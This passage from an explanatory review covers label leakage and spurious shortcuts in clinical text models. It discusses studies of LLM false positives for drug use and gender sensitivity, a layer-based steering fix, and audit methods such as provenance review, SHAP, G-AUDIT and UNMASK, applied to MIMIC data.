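Suppose Dr A wrote the last progress note for two similar patients. Dr A also wrote the first patient's discharge summary, but Dr B wrote the second patient's. Subtracting the embedding of the second patient's progress note from the embedding of their summary gives the change that comes with a summary by Dr B. Adding this change to the embedding of the first patient's progress note gives an estimated embedding of the summary Dr B would have written for that patient. For example, if embeddings had two numbers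 and the second patient's went from (3, 1) to (4, 3), the change would be (1, 2). If the first patient's progress note were at (2, 1), the estimated summary would be at (3, 3). This assumes Dr B would have produced the same change for both patients.

The team trained models on MIMIC-III and tested them on notes from other hospitals. For finding medical conditions in the text, the method raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8 over a standard encoder. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for another task, finding private details that remain in a note after names, dates and similar identifiers are removed. Reweighting does not change the notes but gives more weight in training to unusual pairings of clinician and label. Simple augmentation uses a language model to generate extra examples without matching patients.

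| Method | MIMIC-III notes | Outside notes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard encoder | 79.3 | 66.9 |
| Reweighting | 79.9 | 70.0 |
| Simple augmentation | 80.4 | 66.5 |
| Causal augmentation | 79.7 | 71.9 |

Simple augmentation scores best on MIMIC-III and worst on outside notes, so a team that tested only on its own hospital's notes would have chosen the wrong method.

The gains on outside notes are substantial, but they don't prove that the standard encoder relied on clinicians' style. Hospitals also differ in their patients, abbreviations and note formats, and the extra training data may have helped with those differences too. All the clinical tasks concern what a note contains, and none involves forecasting.

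An example from Feder and colleagues shows how rewriting a note can remove the evidence for its label. GPT-4 wrote both an invented discharge summary and a terser version of it. The original describes a 58-year-old man with a history of hypertension who has pneumonia and X-ray abnormalities in both lungs. The rewritten summary keeps the pneumonia but leaves out the hypertension and the X-ray result. If the label were hypertension, the training set would now include a positive example that does not mention the disease. In the team's simulations, augmentation could tolerate quite inaccurate estimates when training data were scarce. With enough data, reweighting outperformed augmentation with the least accurate estimates.

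### Alcohol, smoking and drug use

A language model may also have acquired a shortcut before it processes a hospital's notes. Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, asked several open models to classify drug use in the MIMIC social histories as current, past, or none or unknown. As in the study by Ding and colleagues, the models classified information recorded in the note, so errors are easy to identify. If a note records drinking but no drug use, "current" is wrong. A model that forecasts death is harder to judge, because heavy drinking can legitimately raise its estimate.

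The researchers measured the false-positive rate, the share of notes without documented drug use for which the model still answered "current" or "past". With no examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B had a false-positive rate of 66.2% when the patient drank and 28.8% when the note recorded no drinking or left it unknown. The corresponding rates for smoking were 61.1% and 29.8%.

The researchers then deleted the mentions of alcohol or smoking and ran the models again. The table gives false-positive rates in percent. "Drinkers" and "smokers" include people who had stopped.

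| Model | Drinkers, full note | Alcohol removed | Smokers, full note | Smoking removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, no examples | 66.2 | 55.2 | 61.1 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, three examples | 48.3 | 38.6 | 36.4 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 32.4 | 26.9 | 36.4 | 31.5 |
| Llama3-Med42-70B, three examples | 66.9 | 53.1 | 57.4 | 52.5 |
| Qwen-72B, three examples | 62.8 | 51.7 | 53.1 | 51.2 |

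The rates fell in every case, so the mentions caused some of the false answers, but not most of them. With mentions of alcohol deleted, Llama-3.1-70B without examples still had a rate of 55.2% for drinkers, nearly twice its rate for other patients. Drinkers' social histories may contain other details that trigger the same false answers. The sample is also small. The percentages are consistent with a group of 145 drinkers, so the drop from 66.2% to 55.2% would be a difference of 16 notes.

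The team tried several changes to the prompt. They included three worked examples in one version and up to eight in another. They also warned the model to judge each factor independently and to choose "none" if the note did not mention drugs. In a form of chain-of-thought prompting, they told the model to find the relevant information and explain its reasoning before answering. The next table gives the false-positive rates for Llama-3.1-70B, in percent.

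| Prompt | Drinkers | Others | Smokers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 66.2 | 28.8 | 61.1 | 29.8 |
| Three examples | 48.3 | 11.7 | 36.4 | 18.0 |
| Up to eight examples | 45.5 | 10.8 | 30.2 | 20.0 |
| Warning | 40.7 | 5.4 | 29.6 | 11.2 |
| Chain-of-thought | 33.8 | 6.8 | 25.9 | 10.7 |

Chain-of-thought prompting had the lowest rates for drinkers and smokers. Sakib and colleagues compare its 33.8% with the original 66.2%, but their chain-of-thought prompt builds on the prompt with examples, so that prompt's 48.3% is the better comparison. About half of the improvement came from the examples.

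A lower error rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a model relies less on the shortcut. When the prompt contained no examples, the error rate was 37 percentage points higher for drinkers than for other patients. Adding examples or a warning left the difference at 35 to 37 points, so these prompts mainly made the model less likely to report drug use for anyone. Chain-of-thought prompting reduced the difference to 27 points. For smoking, every prompt narrowed the difference considerably.

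Fine-tuning on labelled notes helped the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Its rate fell from 73.1% to 32.4% for drinkers and from 74.1% to 36.4% for smokers. The difference between drinkers and others also shrank, from 36 points to 20.

Sakib and colleagues chose the false-positive rate because a false record of drug use can stigmatise a patient. However, a model that always answered "none" would have a rate of zero. They did not report how many real cases of drug use the models missed after each change, so some of the improvement may have come with more missed cases.

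They also found that Llama-3.1-70B, when given no examples, had a higher false positive rate for men who drank (71.2%) than for women who drank (53.7%). They describe higher rates for men as a consistent pattern, but with Qwen-72B the rate was higher for women (68.3% against 60.6%). These figures compare different patients, whose notes may differ in many other ways.

### Changing one word for gender

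In a later experiment, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B discharge summaries and asked whether each patient had a particular disease. They tested 16 diseases, with 243 to 598 summaries for each. The prompt included a sentence stating the patient's gender, and they ran every summary once with each gender. The task is again to classify what the record shows, so the answer should stay the same. It changed for 25.1% of summaries overall, with rates of 9.7% for gout and 53.5% for hypertension.

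The researchers changed the word only in the prompt, not in the summary, so in one of the two versions the prompt must have contradicted any "he" or "she" in the summary. Some answers may have changed because of this contradiction. The researchers also did not measure how many answers would change after an equally trivial edit unrelated to gender. The results clearly show that the model is unreliable, but they leave some doubt about how much of the problem is due to gender.

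Model size may also matter. All the models in this study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and those in the drug-use study had 8 to 72 billion. Neither study tested the leading commercial models, which are far more capable. However, the problem is not confined to small models. Sakib and colleagues cite earlier work in which, in 37% of cases, changing the patient's gender or race affected whether GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first.

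Their remedy, Trajectory-Guided Steering, works without retraining the model or knowing which word is misleading it. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces an answer. The logit lens applies the model's output step to the earlier layers too, which gives a score for "Yes" and a score for "No" at each layer. The margin is the "Yes" score minus the "No" score, so it is positive when "Yes" scores higher, and a margin further from zero means a stronger preference.

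The program compares the margin at the last layer with the margin at an earlier layer, typically layer 14 for Llama-3.1-8B, close to where the model's answer first stabilizes. It then applies a fixed rule.

| Preference at the two layers | Growth in strength | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | More than 0.5 | Push towards that answer |
| "Yes" at both | 0.5 or less | Push towards "No" |
| "No" at both | 0.5 or less | Leave unchanged |
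| Different answers | Any | Leave unchanged |

The rule is based on patterns in the model's past answers. The model's preference usually kept growing through the layers when its answer was right, and its answers were more often wrong when the preference stopped growing. When the two layers disagreed, right and wrong answers looked alike, so the researchers had no basis for a correction.

At the standard setting, the size of the push equals the earlier margin. If the margin is 0.8 at the earlier layer and 0.6 at the last, the preference for "Yes" has not grown, so the program subtracts 0.8, which makes the final margin −0.2 and changes the answer to "No". If the margin grows from 0.8 to 2.0, the program adds 0.8.

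It is less clear why that second kind of push would correct errors, since the last layer already favours the same answer. Sakib and colleagues report that in most errors of this kind, the model generated a different answer from the one its layers favoured, but they do not explain why. The prompt also offered "Questionable" as an answer, and the push may often have made the model choose "Yes" or "No" instead. If so, some of the improvement would come from fewer "Questionable" answers and would have little to do with shortcuts.

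The method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Correct answers were much more common than errors, so this means roughly 400 answers corrected and 200 made wrong, out of about 17,000. Accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, but the alternatives did worse. Chain-of-thought, the most effective prompt for Llama-3.1-70B in the drug-use study, corrected 35.7% of errors here and made 47.5% of correct answers wrong. The smaller model may have handled the reasoning badly, and the scoring also counted replies with no usable answer as wrong.

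Steering also made the answers depend less on the gender word. The share of answers that changed with this word fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension, from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes, and from 25.1% to 21.5% overall. The share rose by more than three percentage points for two of the 16 diseases, high triglycerides and venous insufficiency. For both of these, steering also turned more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

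The best evidence that steering acts on the shortcut is that it fixed 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the researchers changed the gender word, but only 4.9% of the errors that occurred with both genders. Errors of the first kind might have been easier to fix, so the researchers also pushed every wrong answer towards the correct one by the same amount. That fixed the two kinds at similar rates, 13.7% and 14.8%.

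In the social histories, deleting the mentions of alcohol and smoking changed 31.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about drug use before steering and 16.8% after. This reduction required steering twice as strong as for the 16 diseases. At the strength used for the diseases, steering made slightly more answers wrong than it corrected, so a hospital would need some labelled notes of its own to choose the strength.

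## Methods for detecting leakage and shortcuts

Steering can correct some of a model's errors without identifying the words that caused them. To tell whether leakage or shortcuts inflated a test score, a developer has to find those words, and starting without the model takes the least effort.

### Provenance review

In a provenance review, the developer lists every input, finds out when staff could first have seen it, and compares that time with the prediction time. For the invented pneumonia patient, with a prediction at hour 24, the list might look like this.

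| Input | Time it describes | Time it became available | Allowed at hour 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission note | Hour 3 | Hour 3 | Yes |
| Second nursing note | Hour 21 | Hour 21 | Yes |
| Chest CT report | Hour 22 | Hour 26 | No |
| Total length of ICU stay | Whole stay | Hour 97 | No |
| Diagnosis codes | Whole stay | After discharge | No |
| Discharge summary | Whole stay | The following week | No |

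Albu and colleagues point out that a positive blood culture result often reaches the laboratory system more than a day after a nurse draws the blood. They recommend using the time the result arrived for a model's inputs and the time of the draw for working out when the infection began. They also warn that an extracted timestamp may record an item's last edit, not its creation. For notes, the opposite error, storing the final text under the original time, is worse. If a doctor starts a note at hour 20 and adds a sentence at hour 30, a model predicting at hour 24 would receive that sentence even though it was written later.

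The list has to include fields that have no timestamp. The first audit of the event-graph model checked the timing of its inputs and excluded diagnosis codes, which MIMIC-IV does not date. The total length of stay turned up only in a second audit, which examined what the model stored about each visit.

Software can do part of this work. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which predicts students' results from online course logs, describes a program that removes data from after the prediction time from every source before combining the sources. It then records the latest timestamp in the data used for each group of inputs and stops the run if that timestamp is later than the prediction time. The procedure isn't specific to education, but it needs reliable timestamps. MIMIC-III has no store time for radiology reports, so a developer would have to drop the reports or state an assumption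 about how quickly radiologists file them.

A provenance review detects information that became available after the prediction time, including leaks that nobody would find by reading the notes. However, it cannot detect shortcuts in notes filed before that time, such as a nurse's phrase about a care decision or a template that only one ward uses. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a check for templated headers that reveal the label, such as a note type reserved for patients who have died.

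### Searching for outcome words

For a lexical search, the developer lists outcome and care-decision phrases and counts how often each occurs in the notes of patients with and without the outcome. Someone then has to read a sample of the matches, because "expired" can describe a patient, a drug past its date or the air a patient breathes out, and "hospice" can appear in a sentence about a family that refused it.

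Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, had a small language model explain 38 mortality predictions without giving it the outcomes. To check for leakage, they searched the explanations for terms such as "expired", "survived" and "actual outcome", and flagged one explanation. Their list also included "survival", which might well appear in a discussion of a patient's risk without any leakage, so the match may have been harmless.

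A keyword search finds only the words on its list. A developer who had listed only "expired" would have missed "mortem", the word that stood out in Husmann and colleagues' example. No list of outcome words would have revealed the blank padding that Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez's network used as a predictor of survival.

### Training on the suspect feature alone

If a feature should carry little information about the outcome, a model that receives nothing else should do little better than chance. The developer can try this with the number of notes, their length, the hospital's name or the presence of one phrase. For a phrase that appears in the notes of a share $p_1$ of patients who die and $p_0$ of those who survive, no training is necessary. The earlier AUROC formula with $A = 0.5$ reduces to

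$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + p_1 - p_0}{2}$$

In the Saudi data, about 40% of the patients who died and 3% of the survivors had a do-not-resuscitate order, so the order alone would predict death with an AUROC of about 0.69.

This test is good at detecting a single strong leak, but it can miss a rare one. A phrase that appears in the notes of 5% of the patients who die and no survivors has an AUROC of only 0.525, although it reveals the outcome for every patient whose notes contain it. A high AUROC does not prove that something is wrong, since age alone predicts death fairly well. The test examines only the data, so it cannot show whether a particular model uses the feature.

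### Removing or swapping a phrase

To test how much a model relies on a phrase, the developer can keep the trained model fixed, delete the phrase from the test notes and record how much each prediction changes. Sakib and colleagues did this with mentions of alcohol and smoking. Replacing the phrase instead, such as changing "likely home tomorrow" to "likely home next week", keeps the sentence natural.

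Alternatively, the developer can delete the phrase from the training notes as well, retrain and compare the scores. The two tests can give different results. A model may rely heavily on "comfort measures only" and still score as well after retraining without it, because "morphine drip" and "family meeting" appear in the same patients' notes. An unchanged score after retraining therefore doesn't show that the phrase was harmless or that the model is free of leakage.

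Both tests need a control, because deleting any text may change a model's predictions. The obvious control is to delete an unrelated phrase of similar length and frequency. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* acknowledges that it lacked such a control, and that the blank token replacing a deleted word could itself become a signal.

### Attribution on a three-word note

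A removal test requires choosing which text to remove, and attribution can identify candidates. Suppose a model predicts whether a surgical patient will go home the next day, and the note reads "Afebrile. Home tomorrow." ("Afebrile" means without fever.) The table gives hypothetical predictions from the model when it can see only some of the words.

| Words visible | Predicted chance of discharge |
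|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| afebrile | 0.30 |
| home | 0.70 |
| tomorrow | 0.70 |
| afebrile, home | 0.80 |
| afebrile, tomorrow | 0.80 |
| home, tomorrow | 0.76 |
| All three | 0.86 |

SHAP estimates how much each word adds to the prediction, averaged over every order in which the words could be revealed. The three words here, "home", "tomorrow" and "afebrile", have six possible orders. "Home" adds 0.50 in the three orders where it comes before "tomorrow" and 0.06 in the other three, so its share is 0.28. "Tomorrow" also gets 0.28, and "afebrile" gets 0.10. These shares and the starting value of 0.20 add up to 0.86. A real note has too many orders to try them all, so programs sample them.

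The discharge study applied SHAP to a fine-tuned encoder, using the notes of 1,956 spine-surgery patients, 438 of whom went home the next day. Although the team had filtered the notes by time, "discharge", "dc" and phrases about imminent release were consistently among the terms that most raised the predicted chance of discharge.

That is good evidence that the model relied on these words, but a high share can't show that the reliance is illegitimate, because "likely home tomorrow" may be a surgeon's considered opinion. By the study's own account, its method does not fully separate leakage from legitimate planning. No calculation on the model's inputs and outputs could, because the difference depends on what the forecast is for.

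Deleting a single word can also understate its importance when other words are correlated with it. In the three-word note, deleting "tomorrow" lowers the prediction only from 0.86 to 0.80, but deleting "home" as well lowers it to 0.30. SHAP works better than a single deletion because it divides the credit among the words. But if ten interchangeable phrases shared the same 0.56, each would get less than 0.06 and rank below "afebrile". Adding up the shares of related phrases helps if someone recognises that they are related, but not if the model has put the weight on a harmless-looking word that usually accompanies the cue, such as "morphine" in notes about comfort care.

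The discharge study flagged a word only if it had a high share and was also on a list of discharge terms. This keeps the results readable but, like lexical search, misses leaks that aren't on the list. The study describes the same cut-off rule as the team's other paper, so a mention of the second day after surgery could again reveal a longer stay. The audit would miss such a mention however high SHAP ranked it, because it isn't a discharge term.

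Asking a language model to explain a prediction is not a substitute for a feature attribution method such as SHAP. Zhu and colleagues were able to compare 14 of the language model's explanations with the three inputs that SHAP ranked highest for the same patients. Seven of the explanations mentioned none of the three inputs.

### An audit of counselling records

*Note2Narr* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these methods. A system of language models turned university counsellors' notes on 224 students into 981 synthetic counselling dialogues. Classifiers then used the dialogues, rather than the notes, to predict 19 combinations of diagnosis and severity, such as moderate depression. They learned from the dialogues of 179 students and were tested on those of the other 45.

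Chen and colleagues began their audit with a mechanical search for label codes, label field names, complete label strings and students who appeared in both the training and test sets, and found none. They then searched for ordinary wording that could reveal a label. In the dialogues of 14 students (6.25%), a severity term appeared within eight characters of a disease term, and the pair matched one of the student's true labels. For 47 students (21%), the text contained a diagnostic phrase such as "diagnosed with" or "the scale suggests".

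Finally, they masked disease names, severity terms and diagnostic formulations, then repeated the experiment with the same split and settings. The table gives averages over the 19 labels; AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Classifier | AUROC, original | AUROC, masked | AUPRC, original | AUPRC, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.733 | 0.359 | 0.364 |
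| Linear support vector machine | 0.739 | 0.738 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| Complement naive Bayes | 0.734 | 0.734 | 0.315 | 0.315 |

Masking made practically no difference, and Chen and colleagues conclude that explicit diagnostic wording was not the only source of the classifiers' performance. The results support this conclusion, but the comparison could hardly have shown a large effect, because only about three of the 45 test students had an exact pair if the pairs were spread evenly.

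The team also shuffled the labels among the training students 200 times and retrained the classifiers each time. The average AUROC fell to 0.509, so the real classifiers had learned an actual link between text and label. This test can't rule out leakage, however, because a classifier that relied entirely on the phrase "diagnosed with" would also pass it.

The more serious concern is that the symptoms in the dialogues may fit the labels partly because the system made them fit. The system used each student's diagnosis as a constraint when it invented experiences for the dialogue, and a supervising model checked each exchange against the student's label and could rewrite it if the two didn't match. Masking disease names leaves those symptoms in place. A provenance review of what went into each dialogue would have revealed this concern before anyone trained a classifier.

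### G-AUDIT: ranking attributes by risk

The methods described so far all depend on someone suspecting a feature or reading a list of words. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduces G-AUDIT, which ranks a dataset's recorded attributes, such as the patient's sex or the clinic that supplied the note, by their risk of becoming shortcuts. It gives each attribute two scores.

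Utility measures how much the attribute $A$ reveals about the label $Y$. It is their mutual information, adjusted for chance and the number of categories:

$$\text{utility} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the social histories that Ding and colleagues used, the uncertainty about whether a section records drug abuse is 0.905 bits. Knowing which of the two hospitals wrote the section lowers the average uncertainty to 0.867 bits, so the hospital's utility before adjustment is 0.038.

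Detectability measures how well a model could recover the attribute from the text. The program divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one part to predict the attribute, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every record has a prediction. The score is the mutual information between the predicted and true attributes. If the label influences the text, a model might predict the attribute only by inferring the label, so the program trains a separate predictor for each value of the label.

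An attribute is a shortcut risk if it predicts the label well and can itself be predicted well from the text. A hospital's name may predict the label well, but it does no harm if nothing in the text identifies the hospital.

Drenkow and colleagues tried this on 5,201 short passages from medical records at Johns Hopkins. The model has to judge whether a word such as "claims" casts doubt on a patient or merely refers to insurance. The three tasks covered language about patients' credibility, their compliance with treatment, and their appearance or demeanour. In the compliance and appearance tasks, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. In the credibility task, all three attributes had low utility, though sex was easier to detect than any attribute in the other tasks.

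An earlier study of models trained on the same passages supports the ranking, since those models seemed to encode race and sex no more than their reliance on specialty would explain. A shortcut based on specialty could still make the models unfair to some groups, because all the obstetrics patients in these data were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

To estimate how much performance a model could lose by relying on an attribute of a given utility, G-AUDIT adds an artificial marker to the data, such as one extra token in each text, and makes it agree with the label to a chosen degree. After training, it reverses the marker in the test set so that it always indicates the wrong label. On structured data from 34,386 ICU patients, markers as informative as some of the real attributes lowered AUROC by up to about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because a model can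 detect the artificial marker perfectly and a real attribute's relationship to the label rarely reverses completely.

G-AUDIT can rank only recorded attributes, and it examines the dataset rather than the finished model. It also can't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate predictor. In the ICU data, the use of drugs that support blood pressure was highly detectable, but a doctor would want a mortality model to include it. Drenkow and colleagues leave experts to decide which attributes are legitimate.

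### UNMASK: finding cues and testing reliance

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues and then tests whether a trained model uses them.

1. A large language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false for any text.
2. The program repairs faulty code, merges duplicates and keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back.
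3. It looks at examples where the pattern is present but the true label contradicts it, and checks whether the model still leans towards the associated label.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks that the label still fits.
5. The program compares the model's predictions before and after. It counts the model as relying on the cue if the probability of the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

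Ravuru and Srivastava tested UNMASK on online comments, film reviews and sentence pairs from MNLI, where a model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They did not test it on clinical text. The table shows how many cues each of two encoders relied on.

| Data | Cues tested | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Toxic online comments | 10 | 10 | 10 |
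| Film reviews (SST-2) | 5 | 0 | Not tested |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 8 | 0 | Not tested |

On MNLI, the program found known shortcuts, such as treating a negative word in the second sentence as a sign of contradiction. A person checked 100 of the rewritten examples and judged that 94 had kept their label. RoBERTa ignored three cues that BERT used, a difference that a search of the data alone could not have revealed.

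Negative results from this test can be inconclusive. The cue most strongly associated with its label on MNLI, with an odds ratio of 10, failed the test on both encoders. But the program had only 27 usable pairs for this cue, too few to determine whether the encoders relied on it. Removing it lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than removing two of the cues that BERT did rely on.

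A positive result also does not prove that a cue is illegitimate. The largest effect in the online comments came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are surely fair evidence that a comment is toxic.

UNMASK would also need changes before it could audit forecasts from notes. A reader can check that a rewritten film review is still negative, but can't tell from a rewritten nursing note whether the patient's outcome would be the same. The editor could aim to preserve the note's clinical meaning instead, but then it might replace "comfort measures only" with "we will now concentrate on keeping her comfortable". A good model would make the same prediction from either phrase, so the program would report no reliance on the cue even though the leaked decision remained in the note. Rules written as code also capture a doctor's general style poorly, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge.

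### One phrase from discovery to verdict

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's model reads nursing notes from the first 48 hours in the ICU and predicts death in hospital. It is meant to alert doctors to patients who may need more aggressive treatment. Of 1,000 test patients, 100 died, and the model's AUROC is 0.84.

SHAP ranks "bedside" among the ten most influential words. A search shows that it usually appears in the phrase "family at bedside", which is in the notes of 30 patients who died and 90 who survived. The phrase alone predicts death with an AUROC of 0.60. Nurses filed all these notes before hour 48, so they pass the provenance review.

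A nurse who doesn't know the outcomes then reads the 120 patients' notes and finds that, for 20 patients, the family had come because everyone had agreed to stop treatment, while the other 100 had ordinary visits.

| Patients | Number | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Family present, treatment to stop | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Family present, ordinary visit | 100 | 12 (12%) |
| Phrase absent | 880 | 70 (8%) |

Nearly all of the phrase's predictive value comes from the 20 patients. The difference between 12% and 8% could easily be chance.

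The developers next delete the phrase and rerun the unchanged model. For the 100 ordinary visits, the average predicted risk falls from 0.17 to 0.11, while deleting "call bell in reach" changes it by less than 0.01. The model is therefore raising its estimate because a patient has visitors, and it overestimated this group's risk before the deletion. For the other 20 patients, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.79. Their notes also mention comfort care, and when the developers delete that wording too, the average drops to 0.45.

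For this model, the phrase "family at bedside" is label leakage in the notes of the 20 patients, because it accompanies a decision that makes an alert about more aggressive treatment pointless. Deleting the phrase would not remove the leakage, so the developers exclude these patients from the test, and the AUROC falls to 0.81. In the other 100 patients' notes, the phrase is a shortcut, and it would mislead the model further if the hospital extended its visiting hours. A bed manager could reasonably keep the information about the 20 patients, but information about visits would be no more useful to a bed manager than to the doctors.

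## Removing leaked text by time, section or word

Once developers have found leaked text, they can withhold notes from a particular period, keep only certain sections of a document, or blank out individual words. They can also leave the text alone and change the patient group or the outcome. All of these methods lose some legitimate information, and most leave part of the leak in place.

### Cutting by time

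A fixed early window, such as the first 24 hours, counts forward from admission, so a hospital can apply the same rule to a patient who is on the ward today. But the window excludes everything that happens later. If the doctor records the invented pneumonia patient's kidney failure at hour 54, even a 48-hour window misses it. Losing such ordinary medical information is probably part of why Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez's model did worse with 24 hours of notes than with 48.

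Martin-Loeches and Cai recommend making forecasts at several fixed times during the stay instead of once per admission. With a forecast every 24 hours, the model's input at hour 72 would include the kidney failure. It would also include the note from hour 70 about meeting the family "re goals of care", so the later forecasts need another safeguard. Scoring each forecast time separately at least stops the easy late forecasts from raising the score of the early ones.

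A cut-off by filing time, like the stricter check in *EarlyDx*, removes text that staff had not yet signed when the model made its forecast. Martin-Loeches and Cai point out that when doctors sign their daily notes late in the day, the text a program reads at 16:00 may reflect an assessment from 09:00. A lower score after this cut doesn't really count against the method, because a model in live use would not have the unsigned text either.

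Neither rule removes a comfort care order that a doctor signed an hour before the forecast. To measure how much such late text affects the results, researchers can repeat the analysis without the last 24 or 48 hours of each stay. Martin-Loeches and Cai want every study to do this. The table applies these cuts, and a 48-hour window, to the invented patient, who dies at hour 97.

| Note | First 48 hours only | Last 24 hours dropped | Last 48 hours dropped |
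|---|---|---|---|
| Admission and nursing notes, hours 3 to 21 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Kidney failure, hour 54 | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| "Unlikely to survive this", hour 60 | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| "Will meet family re goals of care", hour 70 | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| "Comfort measures only", after hour 80 | Removed | Removed | Removed |

Dropping 24 hours of notes is too little for this patient, because the plan to meet the family remains. Dropping 48 hours removes the plan, but also the record of kidney failure and the doctor's opinion that she is unlikely to survive. The doctor wrote both at least 16 hours before the family meeting, when a warning could still have changed her care.

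Martin-Loeches and Cai raise this objection themselves and call the cut "a blunt instrument". They want to find patients whose notes and measurements disagree, and in stays that end in death, such a disagreement is most likely to precede a deterioration if it occurs in the last day or two. They therefore use the shortened records only to bound the effect of leaked language. They prefer an audit that removes only the passages about decisions and keeps the rest of the day's notes.

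Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.90 with all notes, 0.86 after an audit removes passages about decisions from the last 24 hours of notes, and 0.81 after the developers drop all notes from those hours. The total drop of 0.09 is roughly the most that leaked language in those hours could have added. The passages removed in the audit account for 0.04 of it. The other 0.05 came from other text, such as reports of worsening organ failure, or from leaks that the audit missed. These figures don't include the effect of earlier leaks.

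Martin-Loeches and Cai describe the audit as covering passages about decisions made after the prediction time. A cut-off by filing time would already remove most of those passages. Their main argument is that such language follows from a decision already made. That also applies to an order signed before the prediction, so the audit should cover earlier notes too.

Removing notes by counting back from the end of a stay also has the fault that Sherman and colleagues warned about, because nobody on the ward knows when a patient's last 48 hours have begun. This does little harm in a supplementary analysis, but a hospital could not prepare a current patient's notes this way. The method also excludes stays shorter than 48 hours, so researchers should compare the full and shortened records on the same patients.

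### Admission notes made from discharge summaries

Cutting by section makes it possible to use a document that staff finished after the outcome. Public databases contain few admission notes, so van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, made their own from MIMIC-III discharge summaries. A program split each summary at its headings. With the help of clinicians, the team then chose the sections whose content staff know at admission:

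- chief complaint
- present illness
- medical history
- medications on admission
- allergies
- physical examination
- family history
- social history

They deleted everything else, including the account of the hospital stay and the condition at discharge. For the invented patient, this would keep her pneumonia and medical history but remove the kidney failure, the family meeting and the word "expired". This left 48,745 simulated admission notes, averaging about 400 words. Of the admissions, 10.5% ended in death in hospital.

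After the deletion, some of the remaining sections still stated the outcome in phrases such as "patient deceased", so the team added a filter for those terms. A word-based model then predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.79, and the team's own encoder reached 0.84. These figures are close to the 0.82 to 0.87 that Mahbub and colleagues obtained from real notes written in the first 24 hours, which suggests that any remaining leakage was not large. The comparison is loose because the two studies chose their patients differently.

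One encoder did slightly better, at 0.845, but its developers had already trained it on all of MIMIC-III's discharge summaries, including the test patients' complete summaries, which describe how their stays ended. This training did not use the outcome labels, and the advantage is tiny, but van Aken and colleagues rightly treat the result as suspect. Removing sections from the test notes doesn't prevent leakage if an encoder has already learned from the full versions.

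The team's own encoder used the deleted sections without this problem. In an extra round of training, it was trained to predict whether a passage from the admission part of a document and a passage from the discharge part came from the same document. This taught it which outcomes tend to follow which admissions. The MIMIC summaries used for this training came only from patients in the training set.

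Ghassemi and colleagues raised the issue that early notes may already name the diagnosis a model is supposed to predict, and the simulated notes also provide a way to measure this. When the encoder predicted the diagnosis codes for the stay, its AUROC was 0.871 for diagnoses that the admission text mentioned and 0.824 for those it did not. Most of the coded diseases were already in the text, often because they were chronic. The model was therefore partly copying, but it could also predict diagnoses that the text did not mention.

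Restricting the text doesn't ensure that a model learns medically sound patterns from what remains. Doctors who examined 20 cases found that the encoder did not treat life-threatening measurements, such as a temperature above 105°F (40.6°C), as signs of higher risk.

A more basic weakness is that the doctor who completes the summary already knows how the stay ended, which can affect any section. Under "present illness", the invented patient's doctor might write that she "presented with what proved to be a fatal pneumonia". More subtly, the doctor might describe her early breathlessness in more detail than a doctor would have on the Monday. If someone records the final examination under the same heading as the first, it also stays in. A hospital can avoid all these problems by using real admission notes with filing times, if it has them.

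Röhr, Figueroa and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Clinical Outcome Prediction for MIMIC-IV*, applied the same method to the newer database, keeping the same sections and filtering out statements of death. An encoder trained on the result predicted death in hospital with what they describe as extremely high scores. They then checked the notes more closely and found other wording that made the death explicit, including "cessation" and "passed". They could not guarantee finding every such phrase, so they dropped the mortality task and kept the ones on diagnoses, procedures and length of stay.

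A longer list of forbidden words would have caused false matches. "Cessation" also appears in "smoking cessation", and a patient can have "passed" a kidney stone or a swallowing test. Family histories often mention deaths. The sample note that Röhr and colleagues print describes the patient's father as "deceased", so a filter that discards every note with that word would discard this one, even though the patient survived. Skipping the family history would avoid this error, but someone would still need to read a sample of what the filter removed.

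The failure on MIMIC-IV shows that a filter that appears to work on one set of summaries may fail on another, even from the same hospital. It doesn't prove that the scores on MIMIC-III were inflated, because an AUROC of 0.84 is not suspiciously high.

### Changing the patients or the outcome

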